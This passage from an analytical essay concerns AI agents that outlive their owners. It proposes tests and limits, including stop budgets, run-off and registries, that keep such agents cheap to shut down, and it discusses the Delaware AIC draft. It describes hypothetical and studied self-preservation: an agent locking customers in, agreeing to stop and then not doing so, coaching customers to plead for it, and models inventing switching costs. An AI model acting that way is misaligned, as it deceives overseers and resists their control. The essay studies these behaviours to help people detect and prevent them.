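Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and many of them would die within a week or two without it. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries of fluid and tubing to 60 patients who treat themselves at home. Each patient keeps ten days' stock, but the clinic's staff would need 14 days to take over the scheduling. If the agent stopped without warning, patients would run out after ten days and go without for four. The agent therefore has to keep deliveries coming for at least four more days. A comfortable handover would take 21 days, because the agent would also spend a week checking the staff's work once they took over.

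The patients' needs are the same however the agent came by this job, but the history affects what it may do.

| How the agent got the role | What it may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The owner assigned the role, then died | Serve existing patients on existing terms and tell the clinic at once | About 21 days, or longer if the clinic asks |
| The agent took the role on after its owner had died | Keep deliveries going while clinic staff approve every order | The fastest safe handover, at most 14 days |
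| The agent stepped in during a flood, when nobody else would act | Only what keeps patients supplied while it calls for help | Until a competent person can take over, perhaps a few days |

If the owner assigned the role, the agent did nothing to create the patients' dependence and is still doing its intended work, so it can reasonably have the comfortable handover. If the clinic doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't let patients run out of supplies to keep to a timetable. It should continue the deliveries and raise the problem with the patients, their doctors and the health authority, who can arrange hospital treatment. It shouldn't accept new patients in the meantime, because nobody could be held responsible for what happened to them.

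An agent that took the role on after its owner died has a much weaker position. It let 60 people depend for their lives on a service with no responsible person behind it, and it has no good answer if they ask why. The patients are just as ill, so the minimum of four days still applies, but the clinic should accept more expense and inconvenience to be rid of the agent sooner. Suppose overtime would cut the takeover from 14 days to eight. If the agent had inherited its role, the clinic might reasonably decide that the extra cost wasn't worth it. For this agent, the clinic should pay for the overtime and recover the money from the agent's earnings if it can. Eight days is less than the patients' ten days of stock, so the clinic could switch the agent off that same afternoon.

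In the flood, the agent has no mandate for the work either, but it didn't cause the need and nobody else is meeting it. This is the clearest case of necessity, and also the briefest. The agent must tell people from the start what it is doing, because other helpers may hold back when they see supplies arriving. Its justification ends once the clinic's usual dispatcher can work again. If the agent stays for another three months because it does the job better, the dispatcher may find other work, and the patients will then depend on the agent because it chose to stay. It should then get no more leeway than an agent that took on the role after its owner had died.

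An outsider may have trouble finding out which history is true, especially if the agent keeps the only records.

### Whose duty would it be?

All of this assumes that an AI agent can owe anyone a duty, which many people would deny. Scanlon's Principle F applies to someone who has intentions and beliefs, and a sceptic will say that software has neither and so can't promise anything. The definition of agency that Kolt quotes is also about relationships between persons. Kolt traces the legal debate to a 1992 article in which Lawrence Solum asked whether AI systems could count as legal persons, and several later articles are about whether they can make binding contracts.

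Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that at least four American states prohibit AI personhood, while a draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre warn that such a company would have corporate rights but nobody a court could imprison. They want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control, but they haven't worked out how to stop people from simply taking money to fill that position. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, by contrast, have argued that giving AI some rights could make humans safer.

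If the sceptics are right, the agent can't have a duty to continue, because it can't have duties at all. But its deployer, the person or company that put it to work, can still argue that because it led customers to rely on the agent, it must keep the agent running, even if a regulator wants it switched off. A deployer can certainly owe duties, but it also has more ways to meet them than the agent does. It can hire staff, pay a competitor to take its customers or borrow money to compensate them, so premise 3 is even less plausible for the deployer than for the agent.

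The customers can also ask the deployer why they can't leave, and the deployer might reply that the agent did it on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, rules out that defence in civil cases. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not plead that it autonomously caused the harm. If the shops sued, the bookkeeper couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had removed the export without being asked.

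Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow. The shops would still need a legal basis for their claim. One possible basis is the general rule, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee when it considered the bill, that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The bookkeeper could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the shops were partly to blame because they kept no copies of their own.

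The law fits Robinson's view that blame belongs to the conduct that created the emergency. It lets the shops hold the bookkeeper responsible for deploying an agent with no limit on its number of customers and no way for them to leave, and it gives nobody a reason to keep the agent running. But the shops may be unable to find the bookkeeper, in which case they might sue the company that developed the underlying model. That company couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either, but it could argue that it isn't responsible for a missing export feature in someone else's product.

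## Telling a real obligation from self-perpetuation

When someone comes to stop an agent, it may reply that 40 shops rely on it. The reply is sincere if it matches the reasoning that led the agent to continue. Sincere or not, it can also keep the agent running. An agent that has honestly worked out what the shops would lose still gets another month if the listener gives way. Reasoning can also start from the conclusion it is supposed to reach. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained models towards one behaviour, then told them to do the opposite, and found that the models increasingly made plausible excuses for disobeying. Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning could therefore mislead.

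The most important excuse for keeping an agent running is that switching would cost too much. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) asked 23 models twice whether to replace a working AI system with one that scored slightly better, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Thirteen models reversed their advice to suit their role in more than 40% of scenarios. Biased models often cited switching costs that nobody had mentioned when they played the incumbent, then dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the successor.

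An agent's stated reason still carries some information. In the self-preservation study by Zhang and colleagues, threatening agents with a restriction instead of deletion reduced the cases in which they cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced the cases in which they cited the task. But the study defines self-preservation by what an agent does and records its stated reason separately, and an investigator should also look at the agent's actions first and its reasons second.

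Conduct has limits as evidence as well. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, points out that an agent that values continuing for its own sake can behave just like one that values it only as a means. Fortunately, an investigator doesn't have to separate those two. Conduct is self-perpetuating if the needs of the principal and the dependants don't explain it, whatever the deeper motive. Seven tests can help to show whether they do:

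- **Authority:** Did the agent take on the commitment within its mandate, and before it lost its principal?
- **Substitutes:** Could someone else do the work, and did the agent look?
- **Direction:** Is the stop cost falling or rising?
- **Choice of terms:** Between options of equal value, did the agent pick longer or exclusive contracts?
- **Disclosure:** Did the agent tell customers that it might stop?
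- **Indemnity:** If someone else covers the dependants' losses, does the agent agree to stop?
- **Independent contact:** What do dependants say when the agent isn't part of the conversation?

Authority follows from the law of agency, indemnity follows from a published definition of intention, and substitutes follow partly from the role-reversal experiments. Direction, choice of terms, disclosure and independent contact are new proposals with no published source.

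### Authority and substitutes

To test whether the owner authorized the agent's commitments, an investigator needs the owner's instructions and the dates of the owner's last message and of every commitment. Copies of these records held by the hosting company, the bank and the shops are more reliable than the agent's own. Passing the test shows that the agent didn't invent its job, but not that it should still be doing it, since the owner may have vanished years ago. An agent can cheat on the test by reading a vague instruction such as "grow the business" very broadly, or by presenting a new contract as the renewal of an old one.

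To check whether the agent looked for substitutes, an investigator can read its enquiries to other services and the replies. An agent that looked hard and found none passes, because the test covers effort as well as results. The easiest way for an agent to cheat is to ask for something no competitor offers, such as the ability to read its private file format, so the investigator should get at least one quote without the agent's help.

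Somebody with no stake should then compare the services. Migliarini and colleagues also put their scenarios to models in a neutral role. These models often kept the old system when the improvement was tiny, so some reluctance to switch is reasonable. But the successor's advice generally matched the neutral verdict, while in the most biased models the incumbent's advice matched it poorly or even went against it. The prompt's wording also affected the results. One model reversed its advice in 77% of scenarios with the usual prompt, 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor, and 68% when it described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system.

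An agent can also give way too easily. One that handed a shop's books to the first service that requested them would serve the shop badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of reversal, at 3.5%, but in a separate comparison it accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

### What happens to the customers' way out

Telling whether the cost of stopping an agent is rising or falling requires regular estimates made by the same method, preferably by an outsider. The cost per customer matters as well as the total, because the total rises whenever the agent gains customers. If the cost per customer is falling, people are freer to leave than they were, although the agent may not have caused the change. An agent could pass this test by exaggerating the first estimate, or by making data easier to export while the shops that use it forget how to keep their own books.

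Testing the agent's choice of terms requires a record of the offers it rejected as well as the contracts it signed. Suppose a shop pays $25 a month and monthly customers stay for two years on average. A monthly account and a two-year contract are then each worth $600. An agent may choose the two-year contract because it wants predictable income to pay for its server, so one such choice is weak evidence. A consistent preference needs explaining, especially if the contract also forbids the shop to use a second bookkeeper. Passing this test shows only that the agent isn't using contracts to hold its customers, since it could offer everyone monthly terms and rely on the file format to keep them.

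A sentence buried in the terms of service can pass for disclosure, so the investigator should check what the agent sent and then ask customers what they know. A good notice includes how much warning a shop will get, how it can download its records and who else could do the work. If the agent writes only "I may be shut down soon", that is closer to an appeal for help. Customers who know about the risk have had a chance to prepare, but an agent can be open about it and still make leaving difficult.

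### Paying for the losses

The indemnity test has the strongest theory behind it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent's intention by asking which outcomes, if guaranteed anyway, would make an alternative action equally good. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he could have the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

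Now suppose an agent says that it keeps running to protect the shops. If that is its whole reason, then:

E[U | continue] ≤ E[U | stop, with the shops as well off as if it had continued]

U is the agent's own utility. Suppose the agent gains 10 if the shops are unharmed and nothing from running itself. Then U is 10 if it continues and 0 if it stops, but stopping also gives 10 if the shops' losses are covered. If the agent gains another 5 from running, U is 15 if it continues and only 10 if it stops, even when the shops are fully compensated.

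In the first case the agent is merely indifferent, so the offer to cover the losses should come with a request to stop. The test requires a real offer, with the money set aside and a replacement service ready, and a log of what the agent does next. The log is essential because in 43% of the self-preservation cases Zhang and colleagues recorded, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. An outsider should set the figure for the losses before any offer is made, because an agent can raise its estimate each time somebody offers to cover them.

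An agent that refuses may still have been sincerely concerned for the shops. Ward and colleagues describe someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, but who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. An agent may likewise want both to protect the shops and to earn money for the bookkeeper's heirs, and earning that money is a legitimate reason to continue.

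The offer itself can also change the agent's behaviour in misleading ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The added sentence probably drew GPT-4's attention to the danger, so the refusal doesn't show that it had intended to teach the user. Similarly, an offer to cover everyone's losses may lead an agent to suspect a fraud or a test.

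Contacting customers without going through the agent is the best check on the other six tests. The investigator should get the customer list from the payment company, because the agent could leave out unhappy customers, and should include former customers. The agent passes if customers confirm its account of what it told them and how easily they can leave. It can game the test by telling customers beforehand what to say.

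### Two agents with the same 40 customers

Imagine two versions of the same town, one with an invoicing agent called Tally and the other with one called Ledger. Each agent serves the same 40 shops under the same instructions, and its owner disappears on March 1. Six months later, each tells an investigator that it must keep running because the shops rely on it.

| Test | Tally | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
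| Authority: accounts opened within the mandate before March 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Substitutes: shops that another service would have accepted on March 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Substitutes: enquiries sent to other services | 14 | 0 |
| Direction: cost of an orderly stop, March to September | $19,200 to $8,850 | $19,200 to $52,800 |
| Choice of terms: two-year exclusive contracts among 20 renewals | 1 | 18 |
| Disclosure: shops that knew the service might stop | 37 | 3 |
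| Indemnity: response once a trade association had set aside the money | Agreed, and handed over in 9 days | Agreed, but had done nothing after 30 days |
| Independent contact: shops that want the service to continue | 34 | 35 |
| Independent contact: shops that asked for their records and never got them | 0 | 11 |

Tally wrote a better export, which let three of the four stranded shops move and lowered the moving cost to $150 per shop. An orderly stop would now cost (39 × $150) + $3,000 = $8,850. Ledger put another 12 shops' records into a format that only it can read, so 16 shops are now stranded and an orderly stop would cost (24 × $200) + (16 × $3,000) = $52,800. Stopping Ledger abruptly would still cost $120,000, so an investigator who measured only abrupt stops would have missed the change between March and September.

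The two agents can be told apart by their search for substitutes and by asking shopkeepers whether they could get their records. Authority doesn't distinguish them, because they opened the same accounts with the same permission and each renewed 20 of them after the owner had gone. Neither does the existence of substitutes. Asking shopkeepers whether they want the service to continue doesn't help either, because Ledger sends invoices just as well as Tally.

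Ledger's file format and its failure to look for substitutes could both be the result of carelessness. Its 18 long contracts are harder to explain that way if each was worth no more than a monthly account. The strongest evidence of self-perpetuation is that Ledger agreed to stop and then did nothing, even though the shops' losses were no longer a reason to continue. But it might have been waiting for instructions from its missing owner, so the investigator should check whether it tried to hand anything over.

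### Terry Childs and the San Francisco network

In July 2008 the city of San Francisco lost administrative control of its computer network for 12 days because an engineer, Terry Childs, wouldn't hand over the passwords. The facts come from the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013). Childs was the principal engineer of FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that by 2008 served more than 65 city departments. At first all the network engineers could see its configurations, the settings its devices need to work. By the spring of 2007 only Childs had administrative access. He refused to restore his assistant's access because the assistant might pass it on to management.

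In February 2008 Childs also refused his supervisor's direct instruction to share access. By March he had set up the core devices to keep their configurations only in memory that a power cut would erase, so that they would then stay offline until he reloaded the configurations. When the department announced possible layoffs, he told a colleague, "I have the keys to the kingdom." He later said this was a joke about his skill.

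On July 9 managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He falsely said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that didn't work. Police arrested him three days later. On July 21, through his lawyer, he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The network had no outages during this time. A jury convicted him of knowingly denying computer services to an authorised user, and he received a four-year prison sentence and an order to repay almost $1.5 million.

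Childs testified that he had acted to protect the network from managers who were too lax about security. He argued that nobody else in the department was competent to run it, and that he had denied nobody anything because the service never failed. The prosecution replied that he hadn't cited security when he made his decisions, which was not entirely fair. In December 2007, after a power cut wiped a device at one city agency, he told the agency's security officer that he stored settings where a power cut would erase them so that nobody could extract them. But he also tried to copyright the network's design, and his application put the locations of some devices in a public record. He said he hadn't known the public could see it.

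The California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction on grounds that don't depend on whether Childs was sincere. He argued that the law was aimed at hackers and didn't cover employees. The court replied that this offence, unlike several neighbouring ones, doesn't require unauthorised access, and that legislators had limited the defence for employees to acts "reasonably necessary" for their work. It also reasoned that no reasonable person in Childs's position would have thought the city allowed him to refuse, because by July 9 he knew he would no longer run the network. His refusal denied the city services because the city couldn't appoint a new administrator, add departments or monitor the network. The court published only its reasoning about employees, so its reasoning about permission isn't a precedent.

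Childs differs from an unsupervised agent because his principal, the city, was present and giving orders, but the tests still work reasonably well on him. He had authority to run the network until July 9 and none to withhold it afterwards. He fails the substitutes test because other people could do the work. His assistant had once had access, and a team took over within days of the city regaining control. He clearly fails the direction test because the network had become more dependent on him. Several engineers could manage it in 2006, but later a power cut could disable it until he returned.

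There were no customer contracts, so choice of terms applies only loosely, but he opposed outsourcing any of the work and kept the configurations in volatile memory against expert advice. His disclosure was partial. He warned his assistant that a reboot would erase the configurations, and before long absences he gave his supervisor a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. But his supervisor didn't know that all the configurations were stored this way.

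Nobody made him an offer like the one the indemnity test requires. He eventually surrendered to the mayor, which could mean that he only wanted a recipient he trusted, or that 12 days of pressure had worked. The independent contact test would probably have favored him, because the departments' network was running normally. The direction and substitutes tests would have shown a problem in the spring of 2007, more than a year before the lockout, and neither requires anyone to decide whether he cared about security.

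*Terry Childs*, a set of university notes on computing ethics, is more sympathetic to Childs. It argues that the city knowingly created his sole control of the passwords, and that no working systems were ever at risk. The first point has some force, because his supervisor knew in 2007 that only Childs had access and avoided a confrontation for fear that he would work less. The second is hard to accept, because the city had to postpone a planned power cut on July 19 that could have wiped the network's settings.

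### Two errors to expect

An agent running a vital service can fail several tests without doing anything wrong. Suppose it supplies dialysis fluid to patients and the only other supplier in the region closes. Patients then have no substitute, and stopping the agent would do more harm. It signs long contracts because fluid is scarce, and it refuses compensation because money can't replace treatment. The investigator should ask which of these changes the agent caused, and whether it tried to reverse the others.

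Zhang and colleagues don't count an agent as preserving itself if it first verifies the facts or tries a milder remedy, if it declines to engage with the scenario, or if its work is poor throughout. Verifying the facts is especially important in a vital service. An agent that takes an hour to confirm that every patient has another supplier is doing what the patients need, even though this delays its shutdown.

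False alarms will also be common if most agents are not self-perpetuating. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 agents are self-perpetuating, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 40 self-perpetuating agents and 95 others, so only about 30% of the flags are correct. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 77% of the agents flagged by both are self-perpetuating. But the tests aren't fully independent. When the other dialysis supplier closes, the agent does badly on both the substitutes test and the direction test for the same reason, so the second result adds little evidence.

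The opposite error is to clear an agent that has coached its customers. Ledger could email every shop before the investigator calls, describe the worst possible shutdown, and suggest a sentence for the owner to tell the investigator about what their family would suffer. The shopkeepers would be sincere, but many would misunderstand their options because Ledger hadn't mentioned the other services.

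Customers need to know about a possible shutdown, and an agent can tell them without coaching them. It becomes coaching when the agent tells them what to say, leaves out the alternatives or contacts only the customers who are likely to plead for it. An investigator can look for phrases that several customers repeat, read the agent's outgoing messages and speak to customers who have already left. It also helps to ask for facts before opinions, such as when the shop last downloaded its records and whether another bookkeeper could open them. If Ledger told a shop what to say, that counts against Ledger, but the shop may still be one of the 16 that can't move.

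## Limits that keep an agent cheap enough to stop

By the time an investigator finds that 16 shops can't get usable records out of an agent, the shops already can't easily leave it. Limits apply earlier, restricting what an agent may take on while it is still easy to stop. With a good limit, an outsider can check whether the agent complies without knowing its motives. Every limit also has a drawback for someone.

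### Closing to new customers when the owner is gone

An insurance company that can't safely sell more policies often closes to new business and goes into run-off. It keeps paying claims on the policies it has sold, and it shrinks as they expire. An agent that has lost its principal could follow the same rule, meeting its existing commitments until they end and accepting no new ones. A renewal has to count as a new commitment, because otherwise the agent could keep every customer forever.

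Suppose the invoice agent's 40 shops have 90-day contracts with evenly spread start dates. If the agent goes into run-off, about 27 shops are left after 30 days, 13 after 60 days and none after 90. By day 60, an abrupt stop would cost $39,000 instead of $120,000. The shops also leave a few at a time, so they don't all compete for the same bookkeepers at once. The four shops that can't move still need help before their contracts expire.

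Run-off also costs money, because fee income falls while the hosting bill stays the same. If each shop pays $25 and running costs are $720 a month, the agent starts losing money after about 25 days and spends $660 more than it earns over the 90 days. Unless someone has set aside that $660, the host may cut off the last customers without notice.

The length of a run-off depends on the longest commitment. The British life insurer Equitable Life closed to new business in December 2000 and still had policies to transfer to another company in January 2020.

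Someone also has to decide when the principal is lost. The simplest trigger is a monthly message that the owner must answer, with a one-month grace period if they miss it. The expiring credential described earlier would cut the agent off when it lapsed, but a lapse could start a run-off instead. The main drawback is false alarms. An owner still in hospital a month after the grace period ended would have lost 13 shops and $325 a month in fees. That seems an acceptable loss to make sure that an abandoned agent stops growing.

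### A budget for the cost of stopping

Run-off does nothing while the owner is present and happy to let the agent grow. A stop budget applies from the first customer. Before the agent accepts a commitment, the agent or the platform it runs on recomputes the cost of an orderly stop with the new customer included, and refuses if the total would exceed the money set aside:

K(t, 30) + k_new ≤ B

B is the budget and k_new is what the new customer would lose in an orderly stop. The agent's 40 shops would lose $19,200 in total, an average of $480 each. At that average, a budget of $25,000 covers 52 shops. If the agent grows by 15% a month, it will have 46 shops after one month and pass 52 before the end of the second. It must then turn new customers away, reduce what each shop would lose, or find more money for the budget.

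The most useful part of the rule is that it gives an agent a reason to make leaving easy, because the agent can then take on more customers. The agent has $5,800 of its budget left. Each new shop uses up $200 of that if it can move and $3,000 if it can't. If the agent wrote an export that let every shop move for $200, its existing customers would need only $8,000, and the full budget would cover 125 shops.

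The total loss from stopping the agent can also rise without any new customers. If each shop's loss grew by 2% a month as its owner forgot how to keep books, the original 40 shops' combined loss would exceed the budget in the fourteenth month, and the agent would have to let some contracts lapse. Caution in Carey and Everitt's sense, measured from the shops' position today, would allow no loss at all, which would rule out even the first shop.

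The invoice agent keeps $280 a month and would need more than seven years to save $25,000, so the owner would have to put up the money. At 8% interest, that costs $2,000 a year, or about $3.20 a month for each of the 52 shops, compared with a fee of $25. An outsider such as a bank should hold the money, because otherwise the agent could spend it on finding more customers.

The budget covers only an orderly stop. An abrupt stop with 52 shops would cost $156,000, and the $25,000 would cover less than a sixth of that. Insurance could cover the rest. If the annual chance of an abrupt stop were 2%, the expected shortfall would be about $2,600 a year. An insurer would charge more than that, and would probably ask detailed questions about the agent first.

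### Contract terms and vital roles

A limit on contracts might forbid terms longer than 90 days and any clause that stops a customer from using a second service. Suppose 39 of the shops have 90-day contracts and one has a two-year contract. Once the 90-day contracts end, the agent could be serving a single shop for another 21 months, bringing in $25 a month and costing $720 a month to run, for a total loss of about $14,600. Paying the shop $3,000 to cover its loss would be far cheaper, but the contract would have to allow it.

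Short contracts prevent customers from fixing a price for two years and give the agent less time to recover the expense of custom work. A compromise is a long contract that either side can end with 30 days' notice. Banning exclusivity has smaller drawbacks. A shop that also uses a second bookkeeper has to pay for one, but it can turn to that bookkeeper if the agent is stopped.

Because money can't make up for death or injury, an agent should not take on a role if stopping it could kill or injure people, unless someone else can take over before the harm begins. This rule bars the agent that schedules dialysis supplies, because patients keep ten days' stock and the clinic needs 14 days to take over. The agent could have the role if the clinic could take over within ten days, or if each of the 60 patients stored four more days of fluid and tubing.

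*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a related check when a machine gains access to a service. It separates machines that follow fixed code from those driven by an AI model. A model-driven machine may act only if live control or live recovery is in place, because oversight, rather than fixed code, limits its behaviour. For a vital role, recovery would have to restore the patients' deliveries as well as control of the machine.

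An organisation can also have a fallback that fails when it is used. *HGC* (2026), which is about keeping control when an organisation changes its AI provider, warns that a replacement agent might support the same tools and still break the organisation's rules. It might read a manager's approval too broadly, repeat an order after a timeout, or send confidential documents to a service that nobody approved. A clinic that tested only whether its backup could place an order would not detect any of these problems.

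### Practising the handover

The best way to find such faults is to rehearse. The agent could hand four of its 40 shops to another service for a week and record what goes wrong. The rehearsal would also measure the cost of moving a shop. If each move took $350 of staff time instead of the estimated $200, an orderly stop would cost (36 × $350) + (4 × $3,000) = $24,600, which leaves almost no room in the budget.

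Rehearsals are expensive for a small business, so one a year is more realistic than four. If a rehearsal cost each shop as much as a real move, four rehearsals a year, each involving four shops, would cost $3,200, nearly all of the agent's annual surplus of $3,360.

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an internal Google service called Chubby that failed so rarely that other teams built systems on the assumption that it never would. In any quarter without a real outage, Google's engineers deliberately took Chubby down for a while, which exposed these dependencies soon after teams added them. Operators could shut down the invoice agent for an announced day each quarter for the same purpose, but they couldn't safely do this with the dialysis agent.

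### What bank regulators charge for importance

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, makes the most important banks hold extra capital, meaning funding from shareholders that can absorb losses. It scores banks on five equally weighted categories: their size, their ties to other institutions, the lack of substitutes for their services, their complexity and their activity across borders. The extra capital rises in steps from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The committee left the top step empty at first so that even the largest banks would have to hold more capital if they grew.

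A charge that rises in steps with an agent's importance suits AI agents better than a single threshold. When creditors expected a rescue for any bank with more than $100 billion in assets, buyers paid billions extra for mergers that crossed that line. A rising charge takes back some of the reward for becoming that important.

Regulators could also count losses more heavily when customers have no substitute for the agent. If the stop budget had to cover one and a half times those losses, the four stranded shops would need $18,000 instead of $12,000, and the total for all 40 shops would be $25,200. The agent would already be over its limit, and the quickest way back under it would be to find those four shops an alternative.

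Unlike a stop budget, bank capital is meant to absorb losses so that a bank can stay open. Reserves like this would make an abandoned agent harder to stop, because an agent with $25,000 in its own account could pay for almost three years of hosting without any customers. The money in a stop budget must therefore be available only for stopping the agent.

Some banks shrink just before the end of the year, when the committee measures them, and grow again afterwards. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Checking an agent's budget at every new commitment would make it harder to evade the limit in this way.

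### Who can refuse to deal with an agent

A limit written into an agent's instructions fails if the agent ignores it or the owner deletes it, but outside enforcement doesn't need the agent's cooperation. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson considers agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution, and asks whether making them hold assets would improve their behaviour. The essay suggests starting enforcement with computing power, since no agent can run without it. Hosts would serve only registered agents, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered one could become liable for its conduct. The essay quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent, which any law-abiding provider may turn away, to a ship without a nationality.

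Several outsiders could each enforce part of a stop budget. A host can refuse to supply more computing power but usually knows little about an agent's customers. A payment company can see 40 payments of $25 arriving each month, and can decline the fifty-third payer without reading the agent's code. A public registry could list each agent's principal, its ceiling and whoever holds its reserve, so that a shop could look the agent up before signing.

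soniafpearson admits that agents could get around such controls with private hardware, stolen credentials or a human who opens an account for them. The controls would mostly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding to begin with. That is less of a weakness here than it would be against criminals, because a useful business that grows by drift probably wants an ordinary bank account.

The essay's scheme also works only if agents care about money, because the penalty is losing it. The penalty can't exceed what an agent owns, a limit that the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. A stop budget works even if the agent is indifferent to money, because its purpose is to pay the shops. But both are subject to the essay's warning that if regulators set requirements too high, business will move to places that don't have them.

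### Delaware's draft law on companies run by AI

In June 2026 a Delaware committee proposed a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would allow AICs only in a supervised 30-month trial, in which each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The draft contains versions of several of these limits.

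| Limit | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Responsible owner | One sponsor, called the member; in the trial this is a Delaware company or other entity, with a named individual as its contact |
| Reserves | Cash at least equal to a minimum set by the Secretary of State, which the member must top up |
| Size | No ceiling on customers, contracts or revenue, though the oversight committee may attach conditions |
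| Roles | Any lawful business except banking, within a stated purpose |
| Customers | Companies and other entities but not individuals, with the trial's end date disclosed in advance |
| Exit | A wind-down plan, the ability to terminate the agent, and a duty to fulfil or hand over ongoing obligations |
| Loss of the owner | Dissolution, after which the company exists only to wind up its affairs |

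The last provision is similar to run-off, but it depends on a formal event such as the member's bankruptcy or dissolution, so it wouldn't apply if a sponsor lost interest. The invoice agent earns enough to pay the $1,000 annual tax by itself, although the trial's reporting requirements might reveal the sponsor's absence. If a company has no member, a legal representative of the last one "may" wind it up. Nobody is required to, but a court can appoint a receiver.

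The draft also has a fallback for losing the AI agent. The member must appoint another agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. But the member doesn't have to show in advance that it could do the work.

The reserves are less useful than they look. A company's assets must exceed its liabilities by the minimum amount, but a shop that has agreed to 30 days' notice probably has no legal claim for the $200 it spends on moving, so much of the stop cost wouldn't count as a liability. The Delaware General Assembly draft also excludes restricted accounts from its definition of cash, so money locked away for customers wouldn't count towards the minimum cash requirement.

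A state has the legal power to dissolve the companies it creates, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies therefore pose no off-switch problem. But a judge asked to dissolve a company with thousands of customers would still worry about them, and the Delaware draft lets the court choose another remedy.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, support the plan. They argue that a legal identity gives injured parties a defined target for their claims, and that without one the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would run the scheme, and that Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, the firm building it. The state would also earn fees from each new company.

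Other critics focus on liability. The member is generally not liable for the company's debts if it keeps the company adequately funded, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the law professor Andrew Baker found this protection too generous. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from the governor and warned that federal legislation might follow.

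The lack of a rule on vital roles is at least as serious. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do it. The committee could refuse such an application, but the text wouldn't require it to.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that nobody had introduced the bill by November 19 and raises concerns that it would exempt many records from public disclosure. Customers might therefore be unable to read the wind-down plan meant to protect them. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to be introduced in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

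### Argentina's proposal and machine corporations

Landymore (2026), in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further in June and called for companies run completely by AI agents. soniafpearson writes that under the proposal, agents could own these companies as well as manage them. That would remove the sponsor who, under Delaware's draft, has to supply more money when the reserves run low. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

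Hoel and Aguirre call such businesses machine corporations in a December 2026 paper. They want a human in control of every company who, according to Markovic, would also have to answer for its conduct. Delaware's draft requires less, because the member can be another company and the named individual need only be a point of contact. Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry linking each agent to a human supervisor, with identifiers like licence plates. Their other proposal is stricter anti-money-laundering standards, which could cut machine corporations off from banks.

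Having a human in control would make it much easier to notice when an agent had lost its principal, although someone listed as the supervisor of a thousand agents may not be watching any of them. But even an attentive owner can let an agent become too costly to stop.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have given more attention to making agents accept shutdown than to limiting how much people depend on them. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023, Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues recommended that users always be able to shut an agent down gracefully, and also recommended preparing for interruptions. For example, if someone stops an agent that has sent only some of the invitations to a meeting, a fallback procedure could tell the people already invited that the meeting is off.

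OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The September 2025 version told models not to pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or accumulate resources as ends in themselves. It also said that any agreed scope for autonomous work must include a time or condition at which the model stops unless someone approves an extension. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight.

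Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A ban on gathering resources for their own sake doesn't stop an agent from signing up a fifty-third shop, because the fee serves the owner's purpose. The 2025 rule on extensions comes closer to preventing this, since an absent owner can't approve an extension. Microsoft's rule would help once a cap exists, because an agent told to double its revenue on a fixed stop budget should report that it can't instead of looking for a way around the limit.

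### Whether caps make agents less useful

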